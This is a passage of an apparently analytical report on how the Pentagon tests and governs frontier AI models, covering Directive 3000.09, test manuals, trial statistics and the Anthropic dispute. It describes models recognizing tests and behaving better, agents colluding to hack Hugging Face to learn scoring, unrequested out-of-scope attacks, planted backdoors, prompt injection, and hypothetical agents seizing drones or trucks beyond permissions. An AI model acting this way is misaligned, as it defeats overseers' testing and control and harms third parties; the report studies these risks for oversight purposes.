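| Attacks match the intentions of commanders and operators | Making a model pursue what its users intend | Applies only to attacks |
| The weapon breaks off or gets operator input when it can't stay within its limits | Making a model defer to people when it is unsure | The system has to recognize that it is outside its limits |
| Testers analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" | Finding harmful behavior that nobody listed in advance | The directive gives no method or pass mark |
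| Relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology | Understanding why a model acts as it does | Logs and a general explanation might be enough |
| People can deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior | Keeping a model under human control | Someone has to notice the behavior first |

The requirement that people be able to audit and explain the technology could have the largest effect. Researchers still can't fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer. If the Pentagon interpreted the requirement strictly, it might have to keep such models out of weapons until research into how they work had advanced. A developer that wanted to sell to the Pentagon would then have a reason to pay for that research. But the directive requires only a design that is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the Pentagon officials who decide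 what is appropriate also want the weapon.

The search for unanticipated behavior is promising too, because it goes beyond a checklist of known faults. A conscientious program office could cite it when asking the developer for its internal safety tests and for every case in which the model exceeded its permissions, but a less careful office could run a few unusual scenarios, find nothing, and argue that it had complied.

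The directive doesn't mention some of the failures that worry alignment researchers. Its definition of failure gives an open-ended list of causes, including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. A hidden behavior planted by a foreign agent would fit under infiltration. However, the directive doesn't mention a model that has learned during training to behave well when it detects a test, or one that conceals its mistakes from the operator or works around an order to stop. The "adaptive adversaries" in its tests are enemy forces. Testers who prepare only for those adversaries will plan for the weapon's own software to break, but won't consider that it may mislead them.

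Minimizing failures also has a narrow meaning in the directive, which is preventing unintended engagements. Suppose the model that commands the swarm finds another unit's password, takes over six of its drones without permission, and destroys exactly the three tanks the officer named. The theft would not count as a failure, because no unintended engagement occurred. The Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to detect and avoid "unintended consequences", which could cover the stolen drones. But the principles are general, and the directive leaves it to CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to turn them into testable requirements.

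The claim that the directive could compel alignment work is partly right. The directive requires the military to do serious reliability testing on any model inside a weapon, and it gives a program office good grounds to ask for alignment evidence. But it doesn't require the office to request that evidence or the developer to provide it, and it doesn't apply to most of what frontier developers currently sell to the Pentagon.

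### Attempts to revise the directive or make it law

The directive may change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, described the Pentagon as still revising the directive after United Nations talks in early September. No new version seems to have become public since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. If the Pentagon changes it, a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress and explain the changes within 30 days.

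The new version must be consistent with the memorandum's policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability, which the White House defines as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, is the closest of the four to alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on all four. If the Pentagon added steerability tests to the directive, the new version would require more of models than the 2023 text does. But a model that responds well to steering in a laboratory can still act differently when nobody is watching, so the definition would also need to cover unobserved behavior.

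There are signs that the administration wants looser rules. Adevărul reports that at the September talks, the United States and Russia got several provisions removed from a draft international agreement on autonomous weapons. One would have required the weapons to function predictably and safely, and another would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. A country can oppose treaty language and still keep strict rules of its own, but these are two of the protections a revised directive would need for the swarm and the ranking model.

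Outside proposals focus on the directive's definitions. Just Security proposes keeping the three existing categories (autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous) but making them more precise. It wants the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined, and to decide how to classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. These changes would settle more of the cases above than a general call for human control, because the outcome for both the swarm and the ranking model depends on the definitions. Neither Just Security nor CSIS proposes tests for a model that behaves differently when it is being observed.

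Congress may put some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules on autonomous weapons in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. The draft would write the existing review process into law and explain what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

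The committee also wants a repository of incidents that covers system failures, "unintended behavior" and near misses. It could collect evidence that the directive's narrow idea of failure leaves out. The swarm's theft of six drones would belong in it, even though the swarm hit the right tanks. The draft makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

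The draft had not become law by mid-November 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the act in July, 216 to 212. The full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final version before January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again.

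## What can military tests show about a frontier model, and what do they miss?

Directive 3000.09 requires the military to test weapons that contain AI, but leaves most of the method to separate manuals and guidebooks. The main manual for testing AI does not apply to generative AI, which includes the models the Pentagon bought through the 2025 awards. In March 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a system to test generative models on military tasks. Such tests can measure reliability well, but they reveal much less about rare failures and may reveal nothing about a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

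### The manual for AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains the operational test office's rules for AI. (Live-fire testing examines how well a weapon damages its target and survives attack.) The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, and still seems to be in force. The department's official list of manuals, *DoD Issuances*, included it in July 2026 and showed no changes.

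The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck". It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The office promised to update the manual when test procedures for these two areas "mature". Frontier developers use reinforcement learning to train generative models, so both exclusions apply to their products.

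A system built on a language model can still need operational testing, because the Pentagon's general test instruction and its manual on software have no such exclusion in their titles or purpose, and the directive covers any model inside a weapon. What testers lack is a set of binding procedures written for this kind of AI. Several of the existing ones would be useful:

- Testers keep an "independent test dataset" that has no examples in common with the training data and that the developer never sees. It includes unfamiliar conditions and grows over time.
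- They measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, and also how often it "performed unintended tasks".
- They check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something else.
- Live-fire testers attack the system, for example by corrupting its data or giving it deceptive inputs.
- The program office plans how to monitor the system after fielding and decides in advance what will trigger new tests.

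Counting unintended tasks is the most relevant of these to alignment. Under the manual, a tester would count the nine nights when the convoy-planning agent took a hospital's trucks, if the logs recorded them. But the manual sets no pass mark for unintended tasks, so someone would have to decide how many to allow.

The manual also calls for more access than frontier developers have usually been willing to give. Program managers must make sure testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers also help write contract terms on access to the developer's computing environment, its training methods and the model's "trained parameters", meaning its weights. Anthropic has said it doesn't share its models' weights. If the Pentagon extended the manual to generative AI without changing it, developers would have to give testers far more access than they do now.

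### Guidance for earlier tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible for many AI components". Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with a small change in the input, and the numbers inside a large model have no straightforward meaning. Developers also change their models quickly. It is therefore risky to generalize from particular tests.

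The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software has some property. Early involvement is difficult with a frontier model because the developer has finished most of the training before the Pentagon sees it. Formal methods are more realistic for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers might prove that no convoy order leaves the system without an officer's electronic signature, even if they can't prove anything about how the model chooses routes.

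The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no newer edition in June 2026. The log may be incomplete, since it omits a guidebook on autonomous systems that the Department of Defense (2025) issued in September 2025.

CDAO is responsible for guidance on testing AI across the department. The February 2025 guidebook has a chapter on CDAO's test strategy frameworks, which have four focus areas and give considerable attention to how people and the system work together. CDAO has also been writing guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO that this work was one reason the department's council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

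### The test system called Mystic Depot

On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, asked companies to propose a system for testing AI. The project, called Mystic Depot, is a partnership with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two offices gave companies less than two weeks to respond and want to use the system across many programs, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

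The project includes a set of benchmarks for military and intelligence work, from unclassified to top secret. Bidders must explain how they would identify the abilities that matter for a mission, break them into measurable tasks and decide what counts as a good score. The trade site ExecutiveGov adds that bidders should use open models to set the baselines. The agencies also want an "evaluation harness", software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The harness must work on networks with no outside connection and test new models as developers release them.

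Military benchmarks would fill a gap left by commercial tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that even the more realistic commercial tests reflect work such as coding and summarization, while a military decision-maker faces an enemy that hides its intentions. A model that excels at fixing software could still send a convoy down a road that the enemy obviously wants it to use.

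Testers might use the harness to give the same 40 supply problems to experienced planners, to the convoy-planning agent, and to planners who use the agent. Defense News correspondent Michael Peck quotes the notice as calling for this comparison to find out "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". If the planners do worse with the agent than without it, they may be accepting its schedules too readily.

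The testers then simulate a failing network by cutting the agent's data link halfway through a problem. They see whether it warns the planners that its road reports are out of date or makes up new ones. Finally, automated red-teaming software sends the agent thousands of hostile inputs, such as a supply request with a hidden instruction to divert fuel.

These tests would yield good evidence about reliability and mission assurance, but they would yield evidence about alignment only if the harness also recorded the steps the agent took. Peck reports that the harness should allow safe audits of agents, which could include checking whether they stayed within their permissions. The notice also calls for "gaming resistance", which probably means stopping developers from training their models on the test tasks. Preventing a model from recognizing that it is being tested would be much harder.

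No winner seems to have become public by mid-November 2026, and there is no public description of a working system. Other proposals are closer to alignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon write safety benchmarks into formal testing, partly to find risky behavior before deployment. DARPA has asked for a simulated marketplace to study how agents "adapt, collaborate, or deceive". Testers could learn a lot from it, but it is a research project rather than a test that products have to pass.

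### Fewer people to oversee testing

The operational test office, which would normally write any new manual on generative AI, has lost much of its staff. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The size of the cut depends on the starting figure used. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorized civilian positions by team. A letter from members of the two armed services committees, published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a higher starting figure and cites the same GAO work. A defense official gave DefenseScoop a count of personnel just before the order.

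| Source of the count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's breakdown of authorized civilian positions | 89 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026 |
| The lawmakers' letter | 126 authorized civilian positions | 30 |
| The defense official, with Hegseth's target | 82 civilians and 12 military personnel | 30 civilians and 15 military personnel |

It is unclear why 89 and 126 differ. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilian positions, although GAO's breakdown suggests it had regained 15 by January.

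Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). The Pentagon also wanted to place more trust in the combatant commands (MeriTalk, *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). The argument about delay has some merit, since a second review on top of the services' own tests takes time. GAO found that the changes did streamline some processes.

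GAO also found that the office could oversee fewer programs, with its list falling from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO reported that the end of a support contract disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. The lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had still not produced analysis justifying the cuts and had removed the office's annual reports from its website.

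Fast-moving programs are the most likely to escape review. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. The office's staff worried that the services could use such pathways to avoid tests required by law. The oversight list covers weapon programs, so an AI assistant for general office work would probably not be on it, however many people used it.

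### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers give the convoy-planning agent 300 supply problems, and it stays within its permissions every time. They can't conclude that it always will. If the chance of a violation is *p* on each problem, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking its permissions on each problem would therefore have about a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 without a violation.

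The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean, independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Most failures a day at 100,000 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
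| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The last column gives the average number of failures if the true rate equals the bound. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails 500 times a day. A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A volume of 100,000 tasks a day is modest for the Pentagon. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported that 1.5 million workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. If each gave it one task a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 15,000 failures a day. Many might be trivial, such as a misquoted travel rule.

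Other uses involve fewer tasks but much more serious failures. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. A 1% error rate would put about ten wrong targets on such a list before any human check. A test of 300 trials may be enough for the travel rules but far too small for targeting.

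Testers may also have little time. The same article describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and creates a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Running 300,000 trials in 30 days means 10,000 a day. That might be possible with a harness in simulation, but not with soldiers and real trucks. The most realistic tests will usually have the fewest trials, and so will leave the highest upper bound on the failure rate.

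### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 supply problems, each run ten times. If the agent tends to do the same thing on every run of a problem, the repeats add little information. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per problem and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of those runs. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every run of a problem gives the same result, they count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

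A mission benchmark can deal with much of this by using many different problems. Testers need little from the developer beyond ordinary access to the model, but they do need enough material from real operations, which the military has and the developer usually doesn't.

Failures can also happen at the same time after deployment, because every unit may be using the same model. If an allied army changes the way it numbers roads and the agent misreads the new format, every convoy planned that morning could go the wrong way. The yearly failure rate might still look excellent, since nothing went wrong on the other 364 days. Human planners make mistakes too, but 50 of them are less likely to make the same one on the same morning. A benchmark would catch this failure only if someone had thought to include an unfamiliar road format.

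### When the model changes

If the developer updates the agent after the 300 clean trials, the results may still be a useful guide to the new version, but the bound no longer holds for it. Changes to the model's standing instructions, tools or filters can matter as much as new training.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested two OpenAI models. In a fully simulated environment, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assigned scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who had tested Sol and assumed that Astra would behave similarly would have greatly underestimated how often it carried out such attacks.

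A test would not have to be huge to detect the behavior at either rate. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need nine independent runs at the 29.2% rate and 47 at the 6.3% rate. But the test has to include something out of scope that the model could attack, and the testers have to check what happened to it. A mission benchmark that checked only whether the agent reached its assigned target could have recorded some of these runs as successes.

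The Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the rates it measured don't show how often the public version would do the same. They may be more relevant to a military customer that wants a version with fewer filters. To repeat the test, the Pentagon would need access before release, control over the filters and complete logs of the agent's actions. To compare versions, it would also need notice of every change and continued access to the old model.

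### When an enemy chooses the input

Random trials estimate how often a model fails on the kinds of input that testers sampled, but an enemy can search for rare inputs that make it fail. If a strange phrase that appears in one of every ten million supply requests made the model reveal a convoy's route, 300,000 random trials would have only about a 3% chance of including it. An enemy who found the phrase could put it in every request.

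Automated red-teaming is a better way to search for such phrases, and Mystic Depot calls for it. But a clean result shows only that particular attackers, using particular methods in limited time, didn't succeed. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the attacks aren't a random sample.

Testers can search harder if they can send unlimited queries without the developer blocking their account. If they have the model's weights, they can also calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Even then, they might miss a hidden behavior that someone planted during training. To look for one, they would also want to inspect the training data, which the manual allows for the simpler kinds of AI it covers.

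### When the model recognizes a test

The convoy-planning agent could also behave well only because it had noticed that it was in an exercise. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use.

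Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chat. The models dated from early 2025, and current ones may well be better at telling tests from real cases.

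Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) found that it can. The researchers trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. For o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

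If the agent recognizes 90% of the test problems as tests and always behaves well on those, only 30 of the 300 trials show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is then 10% instead of 1%. If it recognizes every test problem, there is no bound at all. Testers normally don't know what share the agent has recognized.

Military tests may be easier for a model to detect, because armed forces label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Keeping the test data secret from the developer, as the manual requires, doesn't remove such clues.

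A mission benchmark would probably miss an agent that behaves well only in tests. Testers are more likely to catch it if they can replay real operational records in a closed system and compare the results with the agent's behavior in actual use. They would also want to read its reasoning before the developer summarizes or filters it, although a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Researchers with access to the weights can try to find and suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, then see whether the agent behaves worse. None of these methods can yet prove that a model would act the same way when it believes it is unobserved.

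### When a test gets out of control

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

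Counting these agents as 1,200 independent trials would have been a serious mistake, because they were sharing information and acting together. The incident also casts doubt on the scores, because an agent that learns how the scorer works can raise its score without getting better at the task. This is a risk for any benchmark the Pentagon buys.

A mission benchmark that graded each agent's final answer would have missed the collaboration and might even have given the agents credit for their skill. Detecting it would have required monitoring the traffic between agents and the connections out of the test system, as well as the agents' individual logs. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, but the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until July 20. The Pentagon would need to be able to monitor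 such a test itself, or at least see the developer's records soon afterwards.

Running the harness on a network with no outside connection, as Mystic Depot requires, would do a lot to protect other companies. But it could also hide agents' attempts to leave the network, because the score sheet may look clean if the harness simply blocks them. Testers should log every blocked attempt and find out why it happened, though the buyer may not count it as a failure.

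### Watching the model in use

Since testing before deployment leaves these gaps, the military also has to monitor what a model does in real work. Monitoring covers the tasks that matter, and far more of them than any test. If 100,000 real tasks a day produced complete logs, reviewers could check a random 300 every day and have 9,000 after 30 days. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the rate of detectable failures would fall to about 0.03%. This works only if reviewers can recognize failures, and they would find them after a bad strike or a leaked route had already done its damage.

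The Pentagon seems poorly prepared for this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported 378 AI uses across the department. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But CDAO's responsible AI division, which is supposed to help such projects, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganized.

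## Who decides what a military AI model will refuse?

A model can also fail to do a military task because its developer didn't want it to do that task. A model refuses when it declines a request because of its training or an added filter. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public over whether a developer may limit military use of its model more tightly than the law does. The dispute began over contract wording, but by September judges were ruling on whether the way Anthropic trains its models could endanger military operations. It led to two lawsuits with opposite results, one of which was still open in late November.

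### Limits on use, refusals and alignment

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the safeguards on a military model. It describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards watch for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that forbids certain applications.

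The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with weaker outside controls. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means or directly see what the military did with the model.

Suppose the contract for the convoy-planning agent forbids the Army to use it for tracking civilians' cars, but an officer asks it to track some anyway. If the developer relied on the contract alone, the agent complies, and the developer can complain of a breach if it ever finds out. If the developer also trained the agent to decline such requests, it refuses. Neither safeguard would have prevented the alignment failure in which the agent took the field hospital's trucks, because nobody had asked it to take them.

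| Safeguard | What it does | How someone could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Obliges the customer not to use the model for certain purposes | The parties change the contract |
| Refusal | Makes the model decline certain requests | The developer retrains the model, or whoever runs a filter turns it off |
| Alignment | Keeps the model to what its developers and users intend, even without a specific instruction | No contract clause removes it directly, but retraining could damage it |

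The public argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic was mostly about limits on use, though both sides often talked as if it were about all three.

### The January memorandum and Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

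Defense Secretary Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into any Department of War contract for AI services. Such a provision lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits set by the vendor. It doesn't by itself oblige a developer to retrain a model that refuses lawful requests.

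Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military work. By January its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language on these limits from December 4 to March 4.

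The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth still objected to promising that it wouldn't, because such a promise would have let a supplier set the terms.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers military systems, which can bar the supplier from defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened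 to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The law his department cited in its letter to Anthropic allows a much narrower step, which is to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems.

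Talks continued after the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memo that justified the designation by calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president and Congress, but not the executives of a software company. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and officers who break those laws can face trial. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote more bluntly in a post quoted by the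 radio station WFMD that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

If the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits, other suppliers could ask for their own. A headquarters that used five models might then have to follow five usage policies, each with its own definition of an autonomous weapon.

Terms like "autonomous warfare" are hard to define in combat. Suppose a brigade sends drones to attack a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, the commander and the military's lawyers decide whether the drones may hunt for single tanks. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could claim that the hunt had become autonomous warfare, but its opinion would be useless if it arrived two hours later.

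Michael gave evidence that this problem was real. He declared in court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. He also complained that, in a conversation with a military software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation.

But Anthropic had little power to interrupt an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company only hands over a finished model, and can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down afterwards. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that he had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned.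 Anthropic could have sued over a breach or declined to supply the next version, which would have caused serious trouble for a program without stopping a strike in progress.

In its brief, the America First Policy Institute argues more carefully that a vendor who can withhold critical technology, or put conditions on it, creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is reasonable, and a good reason to have a second supplier. It's harder to see how that risk justified banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

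Michael has since attributed much wider restrictions to Anthropic than the two Lin described. In a CNBC interview on November 20, he said that its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the company's general terms, since its policy for the military was already more permissive.

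### Anthropic's case

Anthropic based its limit on autonomous weapons mainly on reliability. Amodei told Michael by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. In his February 26 statement, he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He left open the future use of autonomous weapons, writing that they might prove critical to national defense. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This is only Anthropic's account, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have responded publicly.

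Statistics support Amodei's claim about reliability. A few hundred trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, which would be intolerable in a weapon that picks its own targets. But that leaves open whether the limit belonged in a contract. Directive 3000.09 already requires the military to test autonomous weapons, and usually requires senior officials to review them. Michael could fairly reply that an unreliable model would fail that process.

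Anthropic has two good answers to this. First, a developer has seen failures that the Pentagon's testers haven't. In a January 15 email, Amodei based his proposals on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and said he wasn't second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Second, the Pentagon's checks have gaps. Officials can waive the senior review, and the manual for testing AI excludes generative models.

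Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance on different grounds, arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records from a data broker. Its analysts could follow a few dozen people by hand, but a model could write a daily summary of where everyone in a city had been. If no law covers the summaries, an any-lawful-use term would allow them. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is partly a worry about alignment.

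The Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest on surveillance. If the law is out of date, Congress is supposed to fix it, and a company's contract is a strange substitute for legislation. Anthropic could answer that a citizen or company doesn't have to help with something harmful while waiting for Congress to act. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept Anthropic's limits.

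Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A limit based on reliability can end when the model improves enough, which tests could in principle show, but no test result would end a limit based on values. Anthropic publicly gave both reasons, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure that better models would ever lead the company to drop the limits.

### Two laws and two rulings

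Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
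| Court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force, with a petition for rehearing pending |

Lin issued a temporary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Its order, reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two disputed uses the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing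 military technology during a war.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair process and misused the statute. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. In court, the government backed away from that warning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company.

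The government also said in a court filing that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", during training, to reflect its own moral judgments. Lin observed that the record didn't explain why the Pentagon's tests before deployment would miss this. That was a fair criticism of the record, but she may be too confident in testing, since ordinary tests can miss a planted behavior. The same risk applies to every developer the Pentagon buys from, so the government's argument supports demanding alignment evidence from all of them rather than singling out Anthropic.

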